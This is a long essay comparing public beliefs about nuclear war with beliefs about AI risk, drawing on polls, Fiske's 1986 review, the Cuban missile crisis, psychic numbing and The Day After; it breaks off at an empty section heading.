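# Public beliefs about nuclear weapons and AI: what people say, what they feel and what they do

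## Stated belief, felt risk and action: the terms of the comparison

Pollsters began asking Americans about nuclear weapons soon after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and have recently asked similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some experts have warned that either technology could kill much or all of humanity. Psychologists noticed decades ago that what people say about such a catastrophe can seem inconsistent with how they live. Someone may think nuclear war is quite possible and expect to die if it happens, yet rarely think about it and do nothing about it. Whether that person is making a mistake depends on which two things one compares.

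The social psychologist Susan Fiske opens *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), a review of more than 50 surveys and experiments, by comparing the average American citizen facing the possibility of nuclear war to a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis but imagines her death mostly in the abstract. She thinks nothing she does will change the odds. She rarely worries, although she reports fear if asked, and she goes on with her normal life without seeking support or joining anything. Some people call her brave, and others say she is denying reality. The odds came from a survey in Pittsburgh, whose respondents on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one third.

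Fiske used social psychology's standard distinction between beliefs, feelings and actions. Beliefs about nuclear war include how likely it is, what it would look like and whether one would survive it. Feelings include fear and worry, and actions range from writing to a member of Congress to stocking a shelter. The three roughly agree on most issues, but Fiske found that they did not on nuclear war.

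Professed belief is what a person says about a risk when asked, as in a survey. Felt risk is the worry, fear or sense of reality that the risk carries in ordinary life, and it can be low even in someone who professes great concern. Revealed belief is what an observer infers from behaviour, from what people pay, save, build or give up. Some measures are hard to classify. Fiske treated support for a freeze on nuclear arsenals as a feeling, while at least one later questionnaire treated it as an action. It seems closest to professed belief, since people can tell an interviewer they favour a freeze without giving anything up.

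### How researchers measure each one

Most surveys rely mainly on closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which maps 256 research articles published between 1987 and January 2024, gives a typical example in which respondents rate the probability of a full-scale nuclear war within ten years on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). Such questions are cheap, and researchers can repeat them for decades, but they also draw a number from people who may never have had one in mind.

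Such numbers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the Institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X", after showing them reference points such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which caused the drop, but either way it is hard to read the 5% as a settled opinion. Odds can also be misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers take the larger denominator for the larger risk, so that 1 in 700 looks likelier than 1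 in 500. A comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is therefore much more reliable when one survey asks about both in the same format.

Closed questions are also limited because they raise the subject themselves. To learn about salience (how readily and often an issue comes to mind without prompting), researchers use open questions, such as what the respondent considers the most important problem facing the country. Critics suspected that these mostly measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, checked this against American political surveys and found that almost everyone answers, and that the few who don't answer seem uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to reply. An experiment by Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that on balance the answers do reflect what concerns people. An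 open question can still miss a belief that a person holds firmly but has no reason to mention. Somebody who answers "inflation" may also think a nuclear war quite possible, so low salience is poor evidence of disbelief.

The setting can also shape the answers. When people described nuclear war in their own words over the telephone, they spoke mostly in generalities, and Fiske wondered how much of that was due to the telephone. Some therapists heard far more vivid and anxious accounts from their patients, but those patients were not a cross-section of the public. Fiske thought that in-depth interviews with a representative sample would settle the matter but had yet to be done.

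Researchers usually measure felt risk by asking how much or how often a person worries. One scale that Kause and colleagues describe asks people to rate each item in a long list of possible worries, including nuclear war, from "not at all worried" to "very worried". Another asks how often talk of nuclear destruction gives them a knot in the stomach. Because these are self-reports, the answers may also depend on how free people feel to admit to fear. Fiske suspected that this partly explained why women sometimes reported more nuclear anxiety than men. A low score could come from a person who never felt much worry, or from one who has lost the feeling through what the psychiatrist Robert Lifton called psychic numbing, a deadening of emotion in the face of mass death or its threat.

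Behaviour that takes money or effort is also an imperfect guide to what people believe. Much of the psychological research on action relies on people's own reports, such as how many times in the past four years they signed a petition or steered a conversation towards nuclear weapons. Kause and colleagues caution that memory and reporting biases limit such answers, which also tend to have no consequences for the person giving them. When researchers observe the behaviour directly, they have to guess at the belief behind it. A family may save less because it expects a war or because the rent went up. Inaction is even harder to interpret. Most people do almost nothing in politics beyond voting, if that, so an ordinary citizen's failure to write antinuclear letters is weak evidence of what they think about nuclear war in particular.

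Action also depends on efficacy, the belief that acting, alone or with others, can change the outcome. Survivalists, who build shelters and store food, show that people can act on a risk without worrying about it. They rated nuclear war as likely but did not report being worried, apparently because they expected to live through it.

The evidence is more limited than the number of articles suggests. Of the 256 articles that Kause and colleagues mapped, 22 used validated scales for beliefs, 8 for feelings and 10 for actions. Only 57 reported samples representative of the general population, and most participants lived in the United States, followed by Britain. A gap between belief and feeling in one study may therefore not be comparable to a gap in another, and the findings may not hold in countries the researchers didn't study.

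### Alief, and why it fits only part of the subject

Philosophers also distinguish what people believe from what they feel. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) starts with the example of the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who walk to the middle believe it will hold, or they would not step onto it, but many still feel afraid. Gendler coined the word "alief" for the mental state that accompanies this belief and combines an appearance (a cliff edge), a feeling (fear) and an impulse (to retreat). An alief is automatic and works by association, and because it does not respond to evidence, it is neither rational nor irrational.

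Gendler argued that more familiar explanations do not account for a visitor's nervousness on the Skywalk. The visitor is not deceiving herself, since she readily says that the glass is safe, and she has not forgotten that it is. She is also not weighing a small chance of collapse, as someone might weigh a small chance of rain before leaving an umbrella at home.

Fiske's citizen professes a danger but feels safe, the reverse of the Skywalk visitor, who believes she is safe but feels in danger. One could stretch the term and say that the citizen has an alief of normality, sustained by a quiet street and a full fridge. But ordinary doubt, which was ruled out on the Skywalk, may explain a good deal of the citizen's calm, since a person who gives nuclear war one chance in three also gives two chances in three to no war. Gendler's 2007 draft of *Alief and Belief* also defines an alief as a state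 activated by features of a person's surroundings or inner condition. The Skywalk visitor has the glass floor under her feet, but a missile in a distant silo gives a civilian nothing to react to, so the lack of fear may need no special mental state to explain it.

The idea is more useful when a cue is present. Another of Gendler's examples, taken from the philosopher Kendall Walton, is a man in a cinema who shrieks and grips his chair as a green slime on the screen turns towards him, although he knows it is not real. A film about nuclear war could frighten an audience in the same way without changing how likely they think nuclear war is.

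Philosophers disagree about whether the calm citizen believes in the danger at all. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) distinguishes the judgment a person makes at a given moment from belief, which consists of standing dispositions to act and react. On this view, someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal, but often behaves otherwise, is in between believing it and not believing it. By the same standard, a person who tells a pollster "one in three" and lives as though the figure were zero only half believes it. Albahari (2014) is closer to Gendler, accepting alief as a real category but expecting it to explain less. The disagreement affects how to read polls, because on Gendler's view the citizen may have a genuine belief that her feelings fail to match, while on Schwitzgebel's the poll overstated her belief. The term "professed belief"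 is meant to be neutral between the two views.

### What it means to get a risk wrong

Critics who say the public "mis-estimates" nuclear or AI risk could mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the probability people state departs from the true one. For car accidents this is easy to check, because there are records. For an event that has never happened there is no frequency to compare with, and a single history tells us little: a person who in 1983 gave nuclear war one chance in three within a lifetime was not refuted by forty years without one. Calculation helps less than one might hope. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of a catastrophe given that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A the soundness of the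 argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

When experts estimate that a risk is very small, most of the actual risk can lie in the possibility that they have made a mistake. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure.

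Forecasters have not resolved the disagreement either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which subject specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, debated threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and both groups barely changed their estimates after four months of debate with incentives to persuade. A later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. These scores do not show which group's long-run forecasts to trust, and accuracy over three years may be a weak guide to accuracy over the rest of the century.

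Another criticism is that the public ranks dangers in a different order than experts do. Researchers can test this by giving both groups the same list, but a difference is an error only if both groups are ranking the same thing. Lay people may be weighing how uncontrollable or dreadful a hazard seems, while experts count expected deaths. For AI, the answer also depends on which experts are used. In the tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The college graduates, when asked for a percentage, said 2%, so whether they underestimated or overestimated the risk depends on which group is the standard.

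The criticism that best fits Fiske's story is that people's feelings are out of proportion to their own stated probability. Its great advantage is that it requires neither experts nor a true probability, though it does require some idea of how much worry a given probability deserves. Fiske used cancer as the standard, reasoning that most people with a diagnosis at comparable odds would doubtless be very upset. That standard is a little harsh, because one chance in three spread evenly over forty years is about 1% a year, whereas a dangerous illness usually concentrates its risk in a few years. Some of the public's calm may be the normal response to a slow risk. Feelings can also err in the other direction, when a frightening outcome causes nearly the same alarm whether it is likely or remote, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called probability neglect.

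Even a real mismatch is not necessarily a fault. Worry is useful when it prompts a person to do something that helps. Fiske argued that staying relatively unworried and inactive is "not irrational" if people are right that their activism would have no consequences. She noted that some analysts agreed with them, reasoning that one citizen has little influence and even mass opinion rarely shapes foreign policy. She also warned her colleagues, many of whom worked on nuclear war because it alarmed them, not to assume that everyone else shared their alarm but had suppressed it.

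This defence of the calm citizen is strong, but it rests on the judgment that citizens have little influence over the outcome. That judgment could be wrong, and Fiske herself said that nobody really knows whether citizens can help prevent a nuclear war. The defence also doesn't explain a failure to make private adjustments, which people can make even if they cannot influence the outcome. Anyone who truly expects a one-in-three chance of dying early, for example, has some reason to save less for old age. Failure to protest is therefore weak evidence that people do not believe what they say, and failure to make private adjustments would be stronger evidence if researchers could isolate it.

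### The two technologies from a civilian's position

Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and anyone can look at the photographs, so a person thinking about nuclear war has a real event to picture. Daily life offers few reminders of it. Nine states hold about 12,300 nuclear weapons, by the estimate that Kause and colleagues cite, but almost no civilian ever sees one. People encounter AI every day as a product, much of it built by private companies, and usually for something useful, such as drafting an email or looking something up. The worst outcome that AI's critics describe, human extinction, has no precedent.

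## What Americans said, felt and did about nuclear war, 1945 to the 1980s

Psychologists expected the atomic bomb to frighten people. In the years after Hiroshima, they looked for ways to calm the public and build its trust in atomic experts, and they studied civil defence, the effort to prepare civilians for an attack. Fiske recounts that this work soon tapered off because ordinary people were less concerned than the researchers had expected. Polls over the next four decades suggested much the same, and psychologists, historians and antinuclear campaigners have disagreed about why.

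### Expecting a war, and expecting to die in it

In a 1954 survey, the average American put the chances of another world war at about 50/50. The question covered any world war, but respondents overwhelmingly believed the next one would be nuclear. In polls from 1946 onwards, between 63% and 79% said any future major war would be nuclear.

By the early 1980s researchers were asking about nuclear war itself. The Pittsburgh average was one chance in three within a lifetime, and a Chicago survey found one in two. The figures since 1954 don't establish a trend, because the 1954 question was different and the later two each come from a single city. Opinions also varied widely. In a 1983 national Gallup poll, about a quarter of respondents thought a nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest said very likely or had no opinion.

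Fiske concluded that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little since 1945. That is truer of how people pictured a war than of how soon they expected one. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, collected answers to a question Gallup asked repeatedly about whether the United States was likely to get into another world war within five years. In March 1951, during the Korean War, 76% said yes. By August 1959 only 19% did. The figure rose to 53% in September 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, and fell to 24% in April 1963. The answers changed often and in step with events, which suggests that people had not stopped paying attention to the danger.

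Americans grew more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, with good reason. In the 1950s about 40% rated their own chances of survival as poor, and by the early 1980s about 70% did. Respondents in the early 1950s still talked about life after an attack, including panic, food shortages and broken transport, and 68% thought the military would either protect the country completely or prevent heavy damage. The weapons then became far more destructive. In 1955, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that fallout from a hydrogen bomb might kill everyone within 140 miles of the explosion. The head of federal civil defence said that people in most cities could only "Stay and die, or move out and survive."

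When interviewers asked people to describe a nuclear war, they gave bleak and rather vague answers. One respondent said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." The typical answer contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content and described ruined buildings and barren land more than injured people, but survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human misery. People may have been vague because they were keeping the subject at a distance, or just because they had never seen such a war and those who expected everything to disappear had little detail to add.

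### Rare worry and almost no action

Most Americans reported fear and worry when asked about nuclear war but seldom thought about it otherwise, like the friend with cancer in Fiske's story. Their feelings about policy were clearer, and 77% supported a mutual freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals. Most did not want the United States to freeze alone. Support for the mutual freeze varied little with sex, age, income or education.

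Fiske summarised the evidence on action as "Most people do nothing." The typical supporter of a nuclear freeze did not write to a newspaper or a member of Congress, join or give money to an organisation, or sign a petition.

People were unworried for different reasons. In preliminary surveys, the psychologist Scott Hamilton and his colleagues identified "romanticists", who trusted human goodness to prevent a war and reported little anxiety. "Altruistic fatalists" also reported little anxiety, although they thought a war was quite possible and could not be prevented. "Hedonists" thought war was probable, took that as a reason to enjoy themselves now, and worried only moderately. An explanation that fits the romanticists may be wrong for the fatalists, so a single theory may not account for the calm of a whole country.

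### Shelters and the missile crisis

Building a fallout shelter, a room that shields a family from radioactive dust, takes money and labour, so it is better evidence of a person's beliefs than a poll answer. In 1961 many Americans seemed ready to build one. President Kennedy called for a national shelter programme in May and gave a more alarming speech about civil defence a few weeks later, during the Berlin crisis. The government received so many panicky requests for advice that it hastily wrote a booklet and distributed 35 million copies, according to the historian Paul Boyer in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). Advocates of home shelters launched a huge publicity campaign that autumn. Interest in shelters soon collapsed, according to the history magazine American Heritage.

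Asking for a booklet takes little effort, and the interest did not last. In January 1963 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, showed a national sample a list of eight issues. Only 2% chose fallout shelters as the most important issue facing the country, and 41% chose them as the least important, far more than chose any other issue. Towns hesitated too. C-E-I-R, a research firm working for the government's civil defence office, studied Livermore in California and Norwalk in Connecticut to learn how a town adopts a community shelter programme. It picked them because both seemed about to build shelters, but neither town adopted a programme.

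People who did not build shelters may still have thought war likely. On the same NORC list, 24% chose the danger of a world war as the most important issue, second only to communism in the United States. Some people may have seen no reason to dig a shelter because they expected to die in it. Others may have thought protection was the government's job. Robey (2017), in a dissertation on civil defence, describes a growing debate over who was responsible for Americans' survival.

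The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better test, because for one week the danger was immediate and everybody knew about it. NORC had interviewed residents of four small Illinois communities that March. It reinterviewed 547 people in two of those communities between 27 October and 4 November, which allowed Smith to compare the crisis with an ordinary week.

The Cuban missile crisis was on people's minds. The share who had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" in the past week rose from 28% in the spring to 65%. But only 11.5% said they had done, or not done, anything because of Cuba. Only a third of those, about 4% of the whole sample, had done something for their safety or survival. Asked directly, 35% said they were very worried and 30.5% said they were not particularly worried. Reports of negative feelings, such as loneliness or restlessness, hardly changed on average. People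 reported fewer positive feelings and more drinking, but the share who called themselves very happy rose from 23% to 28%.

These results are at odds with the popular memory of the crisis. Students at the University of Michigan described feeling numb, afraid and helpless, and a Harvard professor said his students were "literally scared for their lives." Both accounts may be accurate. Elite campuses are not typical of the country, and neither are small towns in Illinois, whose residents may have felt less exposed than people in large cities. The two governments settled the crisis on 28 October, the day after interviewing began, so relief probably affected many of the answers. Among respondents, 45% said the Cuban situation had made war with Russia less likely, while only 28% said it had made war more likely. Relief could easily lower people's accounts of how worried they had been the week before,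 but it is less likely to make them forget having stocked a cellar.

### What came to mind without prompting

Boyer reports that in 1959, 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the issue soon dropped off the list. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

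The low numbers seem to reflect how rarely people had nuclear war on their minds more than how the question was worded. The question asks about "the country" and "today", which may have discouraged people from naming a threat to the whole world at some unknown date. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick tested this in an experiment published in 1986 and found that changing the wording made little difference.

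The result could have been different, because a similar change of wording makes a great difference for global warming, another slow and global danger. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found in 2011 that Americans rarely named global warming or the environment in answer to the traditional question. But when asked which problem would be the most serious for the world in the future if people did nothing about it, Americans gave those answers most often.

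The share of Americans who called war the most urgent problem and the share who expected a world war sometimes moved in opposite directions. In 1959, 64% called war the most urgent problem, and between 19% and 31%, depending on the month, expected a world war within five years. In June 1965, 34% expected one, but only 16% named war as the top problem that year. Part of the drop from 64% to 16% may come from how pollsters sorted the answers, since they could count someone worried about Vietnam under Vietnam instead of war. Even so, many people in 1965 considered a world war likely but did not name it as the top problem.

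### Why concern fell after 1963

Fiske's averages make the public look almost permanently calm. Boyer, who looked at activism and culture as well as polls, saw concern rise and then fall steeply. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, began to turn up in wheat and milk. Five thousand people marched to the United Nations after an antinuclear rally in New York in 1960, and in 1961 a new movement called Women Strike for Peace organised demonstrations by some 50,000 women in 60 cities. In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came the following spring, and the group dissolved.

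The arms race did not slow down. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and the later tests were all underground. Boyer therefore looked for reasons people might have felt safer, or thought about other things, while the arsenals kept growing.

He suggested that treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, which he considered partly reasonable. He also thought the weapons felt less immediate once the tests were out of sight. Civilian nuclear power gave the atom a more cheerful image. Specialists took over strategy, and their theory of deterrence held that each side's ability to destroy the other would prevent either from attacking. Finally, the peace movement turned its efforts to Vietnam. At one 1966 board meeting of SANE, the leading group against nuclear testing, disarmament was the ninth item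 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters.

The timing of the decline helps to sort these reasons, although Boyer does not use it quite this way. Most of the fall had happened by 1965. Large-scale construction of nuclear power plants was only then gaining momentum, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave his best-known public account of deterrence in 1967, so neither can have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it. Boyer also says that the public had very little idea what the strategists were debating, which weakens his claim about deterrence. Vietnam is a strong explanation for the later 1960s, but the major escalation came in February 1965, well after the student movement had collapsed.

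That leaves the loss of immediacy and the sense of reduced danger, which polls suggest was short-lived. Expectations of a world war reached a low point in April 1963, five months before the Senate ratified the treaty, and were rising again by 1965. But the treaty permanently removed the everyday reminder of the arms race. In 1959, a parent could worry about strontium in a child's milk and do something about it by supporting a test ban.

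Boyer's history and Fiske's surveys conflict less than they seem to. Fifty thousand demonstrators were fewer than one in 3,000 Americans. The great majority did nothing, both at the height of the movement and in the 1970s. The activity of a small minority rose and fell, as did press coverage and the number of people for whom nuclear war came readily to mind.

### Psychic numbing

Lifton developed the best-known psychological explanation from his interviews with Hiroshima survivors. He argued that they had carried on by shutting down their feelings, and he came to believe that Americans living under the threat of nuclear war were doing something similar. People normally find comfort in the thought that their children, their work or at least nature will outlast them, and a nuclear war could take all of that away. On this account, the fear persists underneath the numbness and affects people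 in other ways.

Campaigners took up the idea because it gave them an explanation for what they were doing wrong. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Scared stiff* (1986) argued that graphic lectures about blast and radiation only deepened the numbness of people who were already "actively working at not caring." It reached this diagnosis largely by elimination. It ruled out apathy because polls showed that Americans knew how serious the threat was. They also reported little fear, so it ruled out conscious terror and concluded that they had buried their terror.

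The argument leaves out the possibility that a person knows about a danger, sees no way to do anything about it and thinks about something else. It is also very hard to refute, because adults' reports of little fear were taken as evidence of numbness, while reports of great fear would have been taken as evidence of fear. Therapists' reports of anxious patients do not settle the matter either, since those patients were not typical of the public.

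Boyer objected that numbing could not explain why Americans responded differently to the nuclear threat in 1959 and 1969. If the prospect of annihilation causes people to stop feeling, it should have done so in both years. Something else must account for the difference, and that explanation may be enough without numbing.

The missile crisis also fits the theory poorly. Numb people should have avoided thinking about the bomb, but among the Illinois respondents such thoughts more than doubled between the spring and the crisis. Fewer respondents thought about death, 29% during the crisis against 37% in the spring, and the theory's supporters might call this avoidance. But respondents also thought less about money, health and every other personal topic on the list, because they were thinking about Cuba instead.

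Later attempts to measure numbing directly have not settled the question. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, gave an attitude questionnaire to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden and found no evidence of "nuclear denial" in any of the three groups. This is weak evidence against the theory, because students reported more distress than their parents and may be the wrong group to test for denial. The questionnaires also have problems. One described by Kause and colleagues measured numbing partly by asking whether people try to learn about nuclear war and whether they discuss their feelings about it, so someone who is simply uninterested in the subject could score as numb.

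Researchers now often use "numbing" to mean something easier to test, the failure to feel more as the number of victims grows. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, ran survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans and report that this numbing, among other biases, increases support for nuclear strikes. The finding is about how people weigh the deaths of others, so it does not show whether Americans in the 1980s were suppressing fear for themselves.

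### Children

If adults had learned to suppress their fear, children might not yet have done so, and several studies found children more worried. The psychiatrist William Beardslee reviewed this research in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986). Researchers had studied the question in the early 1960s and then largely dropped it until Beardslee and John Mack took it up again. They collected questionnaires from 1,143 students, most of them adolescents, between 1978 and 1980. Many students wrote about nuclear weapons with dread. But the schools were not a representative sample, and every question was about nuclear matters, so the students knew what the researchers were interested in.

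Jerald Bachman's team collected better evidence by surveying more than 16,000 final-year high school students every year from 1976 to 1982. The share of boys who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% to 31%, and the change among girls was similar. Over the same years, the share of boys who at least mostly agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetime rose from 23% to 35%. The majority also agreed that humanity had come through tough times before and would do so again.

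How worried students seemed about nuclear war depended on the question. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor asked 913 students in California about 20 possible worries, including nuclear war. Nuclear war ranked third, behind a parent's death and bad grades, and 58% said it worried them. But when other researchers asked 356 students in the Chicago area a general question about problems facing the world, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but adult polls show the same pattern.

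The psychiatrist Robert Coles doubted that the fear was widespread. He concluded from his interviews that it mostly affected the children of well-off parents who were active in the antinuclear movement, and he suspected some young people of faking it. Beardslee replied that Coles had not said how he chose his subjects or how many he interviewed. Bachman's figures contradict Coles's claim about class. Students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of black students expected annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34% of white students.

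Coles's other observation, that worried children carried on with their usual activities, is harder to dismiss. In a 1984 Gallup poll, 49% of teenagers said the possibility of nuclear war had influenced their plans for the future, but this too was self-reported. Beardslee acknowledged that there was little evidence of any effect on what young people did, and that no study had shown serious psychological harm.

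The most useful finding for explaining the adults is that young people who worried more about nuclear war tended to feel less helpless. In California, the most worried students had higher self-esteem and were more hopeful that a war could be prevented. In a Toronto survey of over 1,000 students, those who felt afraid almost every day were more likely than the rest to think they could influence politics, and those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness. A large Finnish survey found much the same. Perhaps people let themselves worry about a danger when they think something can be done about it. Confident, politically interested teenagers may also simply be more inclined both to worry and to think they can make a difference.

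### Whether acting would help

Adult activists resembled those worried, hopeful teenagers. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared activists, survivalists and ordinary citizens in 1983, and Fiske combined their results with those of several other studies:

| | Can citizens prevent a war? | Could one survive it? | Worry | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | No | No | Seldom | None beyond voicing support for a freeze |
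| Antinuclear activist | Yes | No | More than average in some studies | Letters, donations, other political activity |
| Survivalist | No | Yes | Little reported | Shelters, stored food, evacuation plans |

Activists held only slightly stronger opinions about nuclear weapons than everyone else. They differed mainly in thinking about the subject more often, typically for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens working together could change government policy. Survivalists did not share that belief, and they did not even feel much in control of their own lives. The average citizen did not expect to be able to prevent a war or survive one, and so had no reason to campaign or prepare.

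Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, put the same point in the language of decision theory and traced the general lack of action to a sense that individual action does not matter. The underlying logic is simple. Suppose a person thinks the chance of war is p₀ if she stays at home and p₁ if she joins a campaign. If L is the loss she would suffer in a war and c is the cost of joining, then joining is worthwhile for her when

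(p₀ − p₁) × L > c.

A large L has little effect if p₀ and p₁ are nearly equal. Teaching people more about the horrors of nuclear war raises only L, so Fuld and Nevin expected education to achieve little unless it also gave people a sense that their actions could make a difference. They added that someone whose actions never seem to affect the outcome may lose the ability to tell real threats from false ones.

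Whether it is right to stay at home rather than campaign against nuclear war depends on whose losses count. Suppose one person's campaigning lowers by one in a billion the chance of a war that would kill all 240 million Americans of the mid-1980s. The expected benefit is a billionth of a life if she counts only her own, and about a quarter of a life if she counts everyone's. The first hardly justifies writing a letter, while the second might justify writing many. Nobody knows whether one in a billion is too high or too low, so the calculation cannot show that the average citizen was wrong to do nothing, only that her inaction was easier to defend as self-interest than as concern for everyone.

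Efficacy is the explanation with the most evidence, but nearly all of it is correlational. Activists tended to be active in other causes too, so they may have been confident, political people before they thought about the bomb. Campaigning can also create confidence. The *Bulletin* article noted that people are more likely to read a campaign's leaflets after signing its petition than before. It also credited the freeze campaign with attracting millions of new activists in 1982 by offering a hope that seemed credible, and reported that by 1985 many had lost that hope and some had gone back to doing nothing. This fits the view that efficacy matters, but the article was written as advice to the movement and had no comparison group.

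Ordinary political inattention is a more modest explanation, and it accounts well for the years when most people gave the subject little thought. It accounts less well for the week in October 1962 when almost everyone in the Illinois towns was thinking about the world situation, yet about 96% took no step to protect themselves. The most likely remaining reason is that they could not see what would help. The same reason probably applies to the weeks after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, when people thought more about nuclear war but did not flood Congress with letters.

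### Research since the Cold War

Psychologists largely dropped these questions when the Cold War ended. The 256 articles that Kause and colleagues found cluster around the end of the Cold War and after 2020. Kause said in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* that in ten years of studying risk she had never come across the nuclear topic in her field.

Articles from around the end of the Cold War were often by psychologists and covered worry, anxiety and numbing, frequently among children and teenagers. The articles that followed the lull are mostly by political scientists and are about whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons in a given conflict, and whether a moral taboo holds people back. A person can answer such questions without feeling that a nuclear war might happen to them. Only 9 of the 256 articles study activists, though such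 studies are the most likely to show whether efficacy causes action or follows from it.

It is therefore unclear whether Fiske's description of the average citizen still holds. Most of the validated questionnaires date from around the end of the Cold War, and Kause and colleagues think they may need retesting on people today. They found few articles on how Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the nuclear threats that came with it, had changed public feeling. This gap complicates the comparison with AI. The fullest evidence on how people felt about nuclear war comes from Americans of the early 1980s, so comparing it with a recent poll about AI means comparing two generations as well as two technologies.

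## The Day After, 1983: what a vivid film changed and what it did not

Americans in the early 1980s described nuclear war in abstract terms and seldom worried about it. Perhaps they worried so little because their picture of it was vague. If so, a detailed picture might make the danger feel real. The television network ABC in effect tested this nationwide on Sunday 20 November 1983, when it broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Between 80 and 100 million people watched.

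The film follows a Kansas City doctor, a farming family preparing for a daughter's wedding, and airmen at a nearby base. After the missiles land, an airman loses his hair and teeth to radiation sickness, and officials tell farmers to scrape off their topsoil and replant. Squatters kill the bride's father. In the last scene, the dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his home. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of the film's reception, notes that no character expresses a political position. The producers turned down government help because the Department of Defense wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. As a result, viewers learned a lot about what a nuclear war would do to people and almost nothing about how likely one was or how to prevent it.

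Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to have a large effect. Freeze groups organised viewing parties, and one campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue." A new group called the Day Before thought psychic numbing had trapped people's political energy, and hoped to release it. Conservatives predicted public hysteria. Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and the National Education Association issued its first parent advisory. Education Week (1983) reported that one group was giving teachers questions for the next day's class, such as "How did it make you feel?"

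### How researchers studied it

The broadcast was a natural experiment, an event that researchers do not arrange but can study almost as if they had. ABC announced the date in advance, so researchers could interview people before and after. Many Americans didn't watch, which provided a comparison group:

effect of watching = (change among viewers) − (change among non-viewers).

The subtraction removes the influence of anything else that affected both groups equally, which matters because much else was happening. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet, a theory known as nuclear winter.

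The subtraction also removes the effect of the publicity, which reached people who never watched the film. If the weeks of argument about *The Day After* changed everyone by the same amount, the formula gives zero. People also chose whether to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that those who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, but it found no effects of watching.

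The studies covered different periods and different people. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports a national telephone survey of 510 people earlier on the evening of the broadcast and 418 after the film ended. Cross and Saxe (1984), in their report *The Day After*, questioned a random sample of 435 Boston-area residents. Feldman and Sigelman looked at which viewers changed most, and Oskamp and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the film from that of the coverage. Fiske's 1986 review drew on early results from all of these teams and several others.

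### More thought, bleaker pictures and a short-lived fear

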